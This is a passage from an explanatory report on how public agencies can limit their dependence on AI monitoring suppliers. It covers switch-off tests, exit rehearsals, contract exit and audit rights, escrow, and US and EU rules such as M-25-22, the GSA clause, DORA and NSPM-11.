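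Running a second system in parallel can also shorten an exit from the first, because the second already has working connections to the agency's data. But a system that handles 5% of the claims well may not handle all of them, and for some agencies the second contract may cost more than the extra security is worth.

### Switching the system off for a day

A *switch-off test* measures what staff can do without the system. The benefits office could hide the alerts for a day while the system keeps running. Investigators would follow the fallback procedure and choose their own cases. They would record how many cases they clear and how much fraud they find. The next morning, the office would compare their results with the hidden alerts and follow up anything urgent they missed.

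If the 18 investigators clear only 300 cases instead of the 450 the office expected, they can handle 15% of the normal number of alerts. The test might also show that only one person knows how to request bank records without the system, or that the manual still lists a team that closed three years ago.

To find out whether other software depends on the system, the office would have to disconnect it completely, not just hide its alerts. The office might discover that the payments system won't release money without a risk score, so it would be wise to try this on a copy of the software first.

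A one-day test without the system will probably make the office look better prepared than it is, because managers know the date, staff can postpone difficult work, and investigators still remember last week's alerts. Longer or unannounced tests would be more realistic but riskier. An air-defence unit, for example, shouldn't switch off its radar while on duty, but it could run the same test in an exercise.

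Unplanned outages can provide similar evidence. In a 2024 working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its absence to affect markets. An agency could likewise compare its results on days when its system failed with those on ordinary days, but it would have to allow for the possibility that outages happen on unusually busy days, when results would differ anyway.

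### Rehearsing a transfer

An *exit rehearsal* tests whether the agency could move to another supplier. The agency exports a month of records to a rival or an in-house team, which must load them, rebuild the connections and process the cases without the current supplier's help. The agency times each step and checks what is missing at the end.

New York's police might have discovered the problem with the file format before they tried to leave Palantir if they had run a trial export in the second year of the contract, while they still had time to negotiate a solution.

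A rehearsal also improves the estimate of how long an exit would take. If the results suggest that data migration needs 150 days rather than 120, the gap in the earlier example grows from 210 days to 240. Estimating the full migration time from a small sample takes some care, because writing a program to convert the records may take as long for one month of data as for ten years, while correcting errors by hand takes longer with every extra record.

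The cost of a rehearsal may be hard to justify for a minor system. Agencies that use the same product could share one, since they would face many of the same problems with formats and connections. Each agency would still have to test its own customisations and might need to keep sensitive records on its own computers.

A rehearsal with a friendly supplier can't show what would happen if the relationship broke down. The supplier might be slow to hand over data, refuse to explain its file formats or charge heavily for help. The law and the contract would largely determine how much it could obstruct the agency.

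## Exit rights, audit rights and fallback procedures in law and contract

Agencies can use their contracts to protect themselves against dependence, and some laws require them to. Exit terms make it easier to leave a supplier. Audit terms let an agency find out how well a system works, and fallback terms keep the work going when the system is off. These terms are easy to write, but nearly all of them take staff, money or time to use.

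### Break clauses and transition help

A *break clause* lets an agency end a contract early on a set date, usually after giving notice. It removes the legal obstacle to leaving but not the practical ones. The NHS had the right to end its contract with Palantir in March 2027, but ministers extended it because no replacement was ready.

Suppliers can often end contracts too. In an earlier example, a benefits office needed 300 days to move to a new system but its supplier could leave with 90 days' notice, so the office could have spent 210 days without a system. A contract requiring the supplier to give 300 days' notice would close this gap. The supplier would probably charge for this, since it might have to spend ten months serving a customer it no longer wanted. A supplier that goes bankrupt may be unable to keep the service running for the full notice period.

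*Transition help* is a supplier's duty to keep its service running after the contract ends and to assist with the move. DORA, the EU law on financial firms' use of technology, has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 30 requires contracts for technology services that support a critical function to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. DORA doesn't cover public agencies, but they could include the same term in their own contracts.

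An agency should agree the price of exit help at the start of the contract. If it waits until it has given notice, only the supplier it is leaving can provide that help, and the supplier can charge a great deal for it.

The Pentagon's move off Claude is the best evidence for transition help. But Anthropic had volunteered its help, so the case supports having a transition period more than it supports any particular contract clause.

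### Code and models held by a third party

Agencies use *escrow* mainly to prepare for a supplier's bankruptcy. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent third party, which releases it to the agency if an agreed event occurs. The agency can then keep the software running or pay someone else to do so.

An AI system can't run on its code alone, so the escrow deposit would also have to include the trained model, the alert thresholds and the programs that prepare the data. The supplier would have to update the deposit with every new version. A supplier that builds on another company's language model can't deposit that model because it doesn't have a copy. Palantir, for example, could have put Maven's own software in escrow, but not Claude.

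Even a complete escrow deposit is useless to an agency that has nobody to run it. While the supplier is still in business, an agency can pay an outside firm to build a working copy from the deposit, which would show whether an essential file is missing. For AI monitoring systems, the case for escrow rests more on argument than on a record of cases where it worked. An agency that already runs an open model on its own computers has much of the same protection and doesn't have to wait for a third party to release anything.

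### Portability in European and American rules

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given cloud customers, including public agencies, a legal right to switch providers. A contract can't require the customer to give more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs, and must be able to retrieve its data for at least 30 days after the transition ends. Providers can charge no more than their own costs for switching, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it.

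The Act helps least with the systems that are hardest to leave. If a provider has mostly custom-built a service for one customer and doesn't sell it widely, the service is exempt from the ban on switching charges and from some of the technical duties. The right to export data also excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so a similar law might not have settled the dispute between New York's police and Palantir.

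Switching charges may also be a small part of the total cost of leaving. In the earlier pricing example, leaving cost 15 million, of which 4 million was for moving records. If the incumbent's fees make up 1 million of that, abolishing them lowers the switching cost to 14 million and the incumbent's price ceiling from 13 million to 12.8 million a year.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires federal agencies' AI contracts to include protections against lock-in. The protections can vary, but they include knowledge transfer from the supplier, portable data and models, rights to code and models the supplier produces under the contract, and transparent pricing. The rules cover contracts put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older ones that an agency renews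 or extends after that date.

Of these protections, only knowledge transfer addresses staff skills. A supplier can teach staff how its software works, but may know little about how to find fraud without it.

The memorandum also tells agencies to agree on data formats, expiry dates and a transfer plan with the supplier as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. An agency would do better to rehearse the exit before that decision, when it has more time to fix problems such as an unusable file format and the supplier still hopes for a renewal.

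Nobody seems to have measured whether these portability rules make agencies more likely to switch vendors or whether they lower the price agencies pay. Researchers could study this by comparing contracts that agencies renewed just before M-25-22's start date of 30 September 2025 with those renewed just after, though some agencies may have renewed early to avoid the new terms.

### The US purchasing agency's AI clause

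The General Services Administration (GSA) has turned part of this policy into standard contract language. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over a similar demand a few weeks earlier. GSA revised the draft in June, and PSC (2026), a trade body for contractors, welcomed a narrower licence.

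GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a "class deviation", an exception to GSA's own regulations that the agency can withdraw. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

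The final clause covers only large language models, and only when the model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of it. A gunshot detector or fraud-scoring system without a language model is therefore not covered, although M-25-22 may still apply if a federal agency buys it.

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes exit terms that require suppliers to support the export of government data in open or standard formats, provide suitable interfaces, and avoid restrictions that would seriously hinder a move to another service. These terms override a supplier's own commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so a supplier can't use its standard licence to avoid them.

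At the end of the contract, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and any custom developments, including models it tuned on that data, unless the contracting officer orders otherwise in writing. This protects confidential records, but an agency that forgets to ask for a copy of its tuned model will lose the part of the system most useful to its next supplier.

Logs may also stay with the vendor when the contract ends. Mondaq notes that the definition of government data includes "Data Outputs", a term that excludes metadata and logs. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a separate duty to provide an audit trail through a programming interface, at least for systems that work through intermediate steps such as searching for documents. It seems wiser for an agency to download that trail regularly during the contract than to argue about it at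 the end.

Some of the protections look thin when set against the time and money an exit takes:

- A supplier must give 30 days' notice before it replaces the language model. If an agency needs 180 days to certify a new one, it has to use an uncertified model for 150 days or do without.
- When the model's developer retires it, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. The agency's total notice therefore depends on how much warning the developer gives its customers.
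- If the government ends an order because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is limited to 25% of the order's value. On an order of 2 million, the most it would pay is 500,000. On a promotional order of $1, it would be 25 cents.

The clause may even discourage the use of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters are public, although such models would protect an agency if the developer withdrew. PSC said the June draft would have passed unworkable duties down to the developers of these models. FedScoop reports that the final clause exempts fully open models, whose code and data are also public, from the rules on foreign control, but does not exempt models for which only the weights are public. A contractor may therefore prefer a closed model whose developer will sign the paperwork.

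### Access to logs and independent tests

Audit rights address another part of dependence, the agency's inability to tell what it would lose by leaving. For a monitoring system, the most valuable log records what the system examined but didn't flag. If the log includes a score for every claim, a benefits office can investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims. When a tip later exposes a fraud, the office can look up how the system scored that claim.

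Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is short for benefit fraud, because if a fraud comes to light two years after the claim, a benefits office may no longer be able to find out whether its system missed it. But storing scores for every honest claimant for years would intrude on many people's privacy, so the office might keep long-term records for only a random sample.

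M-25-22 has fairly strong rules on testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the real data as closely as possible. The supplier should not have access to the test data, because it could then tune its system to the test. The supplier must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation.

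Keeping test data from the supplier is difficult when the supplier hosts the system, because the test cases pass through its computers. The office may therefore need new cases for every test. Preparing 500 files each quarter, at two hours per file, would take 4,000 hours a year and occupy more than two of the office's 40 investigators full-time.

Agencies may instead let the supplier do the testing, provided the results are detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce "if practicable". An office short of staff will be tempted to do this. But the large benefit of audits in Burnat and Davidson's model depends on an independent auditor, so a supplier's own test wouldn't provide it.

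Of these tools, independent testing probably has the best evidence behind it, because public auditors have used it or something close to it. New York's auditors, for example, found that police had confirmed few gunshot alerts, which the supplier's performance score could not have shown. It is less certain that an agency will act on such findings, since New York's police rejected the auditors' advice.

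### The right to publish results

Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the supplier tests its system or what the tests found. The memorandum provides no right to publish this information, and only federal executive agencies can use its shared repository of contract terms and other tools.

This matters because many agencies buy the same products. If a federal agency found a serious fault in a fraud system that states also use, the states might have to pay for their own tests to discover it.

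Suppliers object that publishing test results would reveal trade secrets, and agencies worry that it would help fraudsters. The second concern is reasonable if the results describe which kinds of fraud the system misses. An agency could publish the overall miss rate and the method of testing, but keep the individual cases secret. Fraudsters would then learn that the system misses, for example, 40% of fraud, but not which kinds it misses.

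### Duties to keep a human alternative

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that systems for detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime or identifying people by their faces in public are high-impact when officials base decisions on them.

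Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the systems must have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, to appeal. If a system doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it.

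None of this requires staff to practise working without the system. The required training covers how to interpret and act on the AI's output. Appeals keep some people working on individual cases, but these cases involve claimants the system has flagged, so those people get no practice at finding fraud it missed.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, comes closer to calling for a human alternative. It recommends that organisations consider viable methods that don't use AI, prepare for failures of outside suppliers' high-risk systems, and assign responsibility for switching a system off. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't set a minimum performance level for the alternative.

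DORA has the strictest rule on preparation. Article 28 requires financial firms to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. Firms must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house, test the plans sufficiently and review them periodically. A public agency under the same rule would have to test its exit plan, but it could comply by having a second supplier, even if none of its staff could do the work by hand.

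Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Two people must generally confirm a match from remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 or later. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

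The requirement for authority is sensible because Canada's disease-alert analysts had the skill to issue warnings but needed their managers' permission. Confirmation by two people gives less protection than it seems to if both have learnt to trust the same software.

### When human review is a formality

A reviewer who has ten minutes per alert and hasn't worked an ordinary case for years may approve whatever the system suggests, and the law would still count this as human oversight. Experiments on automation bias make the concern plausible, although people catch more errors in some settings than in others.

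An agency can test whether its investigators catch false alerts by mixing prepared ones in with the real ones. Suppose an investigator receives 20 alerts about invented claimants whose files contain clear evidence of honesty. If she clears eight and recommends action against the other 12, she catches 40% of the errors. The test harms nobody, provided someone removes the invented claimants before the office acts on them. The agency can also use it to learn whether more time or training helps.

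The other response is to have investigators regularly work without alerts. If each of the 40 investigators did so one day a month, the office would lose 480 working days a year. At 220 working days per person, that is the time of about 2.2 investigators, or 5.5% of the staff. Even for pilots, there is little evidence that required practice preserves skill, so an office that adopted it should measure its effect.

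### Waivers

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That case is easier to make the more an agency depends on a system, so a rule requiring agencies to stop using badly managed AI is likely to be weakest for the systems they would find hardest to give up.

The waivers at least leave a record. The officer has to justify each one in writing, confirm it every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary where law and policy allow. A series of renewed waivers for the same system would be good evidence of dependence.

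A revised Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gave the department's chief AI officer a broader power. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy, but must document the reasons. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects that the waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and require no notice to Congress or the public.

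This could matter for the department's large monitoring contracts. In September its immigration enforcement agency awarded a Thomson Reuters subsidiary $125 million for services that would let it monitor a million people. An agency spokesperson said officials would check any AI in the contract against the directive.

### Which agencies the rules cover

National security agencies have separate rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role.

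| Rule | Applies from | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | January 2023 | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it |
| DORA | 17 January 2025 | EU financial firms |
| EU Data Act, switching rules | 12 September 2025 | Cloud services sold to customers in the EU |
| M-25-22 | 30 September 2025 | AI purchases by US federal agencies, except intelligence agencies and national security systems |
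| M-25-21, minimum practices | 3 April 2026 | High-impact AI in US federal agencies, except intelligence agencies and national security systems |
| NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | AI in US national security agencies |
| GSA clause | 19 October 2026 | Language-model systems bought through GSA |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 or later | High-risk AI in the EU, except for military and national security purposes |

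Many of the best-documented cases of dependence and failure fall outside the binding rules. Michigan's unemployment agency and the police in New York and Chicago aren't federal bodies, and the NHS and the Metropolitan Police are outside the EU. These bodies have to rely on their own governments' procurement rules and on what they can negotiate.

Where rules do apply, they can be hard to follow. FAS, a US science policy group, found that agencies and suppliers struggled to tell when in a purchase they should assess risks, because the guidance on AI comes on top of ordinary procurement law. An agency that is unsure of the timing may not ask about lock-in until after it has chosen a supplier.

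### Several suppliers at once

NSPM-11 blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had already started doing this after its dispute with Anthropic.

The memorandum also requires these agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is *able* to disable an AI system they depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. A clause can forbid a supplier to switch off a model it hosts, and make it pay damages if it does, but the supplier can still switch it off. To remove that ability, an agency needs to control a copy of the model.

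To be a working fallback, a second supplier needs security approval, connections to the data and staff who know its product, as well as a contract. An agency can keep the supplier ready by giving it a share of the work. Suppose a benefits office pays a second supplier 2 million a year to process a tenth of its claims, and this lowers the cost of switching fully to that supplier from 15 million to 5 million. The most the incumbent can charge then falls from 13 million to 11 million a year. If the incumbent would otherwise have charged the maximum, this saving covers the cost of the second contract. If competition would have kept the price near 10 million anyway, the office pays up to 2 million a year for the fallback.

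The suppliers may also fail together. Suppose each of two systems is down 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. But if half of each system's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, both are down together about 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. An agency can avoid much of this by requiring the second supplier to use a different cloud, but few clouds are approved for classified work, so the agency may have little choice.

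Shared blind spots are harder to avoid, because running a second fraud model on a different cloud doesn't help if both models were trained on the same past cases. A second system that works differently, such as hand-written rules or a small team that reads randomly chosen claims, would help more.

NSPM-11 could also reduce the number of suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These might include a company that insists on its own limits on military use. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for work that national security requires, and they must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants. These reports would show which suppliers the government couldn't do without, but the public is unlikely to see them.

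The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the main evidence that having several suppliers works, although the Pentagon had to bring most of the new models onto its networks during the move. An agency already using a second supplier should be able to switch faster, but this is untested.

### Building in-house and the MARS dispute

An agency that builds its own system owns the code and can change it without asking anyone. It also employs people who understand the system well enough to specify a replacement. The British housing ministry says it saved millions by replacing Palantir's refugee-housing software with its own.

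The Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, has spent eight years developing the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace a data system that dates from the Cold War. In May 2026 Palantir was fighting for the right to bid for the work, according to an Axios report relayed by Mint. The company argued that the agency was wasting taxpayers' money, getting unreliable results and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product.

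Since 1994, US law has directed agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs. Palantir won a case against the US Army under that law in 2016, when a federal judge ruled that the Army hadn't properly considered commercial alternatives to an intelligence system it wanted to have built. NSPM-11, issued a few weeks after the MARS dispute became public, similarly favors commercial products. It allows national security agencies to develop AI internally where a commercial product isn't appropriate "due to security or mission limitations".

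Palantir has an interest in the outcome, and Mint gives no figures for what MARS has cost or how well it works. Still, an official in the Trump administration said the government might scrap MARS and redesign it because AI had advanced so much in the eight years since the programme began.

The Defense Intelligence Agency could reply that owning its system is worth paying extra for, and a competition would show how much extra. If the best commercial bid were 100 million and finishing MARS would cost 130 million, the agency would be paying 30 million for independence. It would also have to add the cost of eventually leaving the commercial supplier to the bid, since a low opening bid from a company that expects to be hard to replace is a poor guide to the price in ten years. With that cost included, independence might cost little extra.

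An agency that builds its system in-house depends on its own staff. If three engineers understand the system and two resign, no exit clause will solve the problem. Sharing the work among agencies spreads this risk. The Homeland Security directive requires the department to share its custom code and models across government and, where practicable, to publish the code. Bowman welcomes the openness but warns that one office may adopt a model that another office built and reviewed for a different purpose.

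The evidence on building in-house comes from a few cases, and most of the successful ones were smaller than MARS. Building in-house seems a good choice when the task is narrow and the team is stable, but risky for a system that hundreds of other systems rely on.

### How much protection to buy

Exit rights, audit rights and fallback procedures often work only in combination. Ten years of exported records can't replace the judgement of the investigators who made them, and an agency that changes supplier still needs people who can tell whether the new system works well. A few permanent staff who test the current system could also assess its successor.

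Spare capacity costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it has to be worth the price. If an investigator costs £50,000 a year, one day a month of practice for all 40 costs about £110,000 a year, or £1.1 million over ten years. The DWP's fraud model for benefit advances saved less than £5 million in three years, which is under £140,000 a month. If a system like that failed for one month in ten years, the practice would cost about eight times as much as the failure, even if the practised staff caught everything the system would have caught.

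For a system of that kind, the expense of practice has to be justified by the fraud that the system misses while it is working, not by preparation for breakdowns. The DWP estimates that this fraud could be anything up to £60 million in a single year. If investigators spend their practice days checking random claims that the system didn't flag, the office can narrow that range and find out whether it needs a better system. The calculation is different for an air-defence unit, which could lose more in the first hour of a breakdown than it would spend on practice in a decade.
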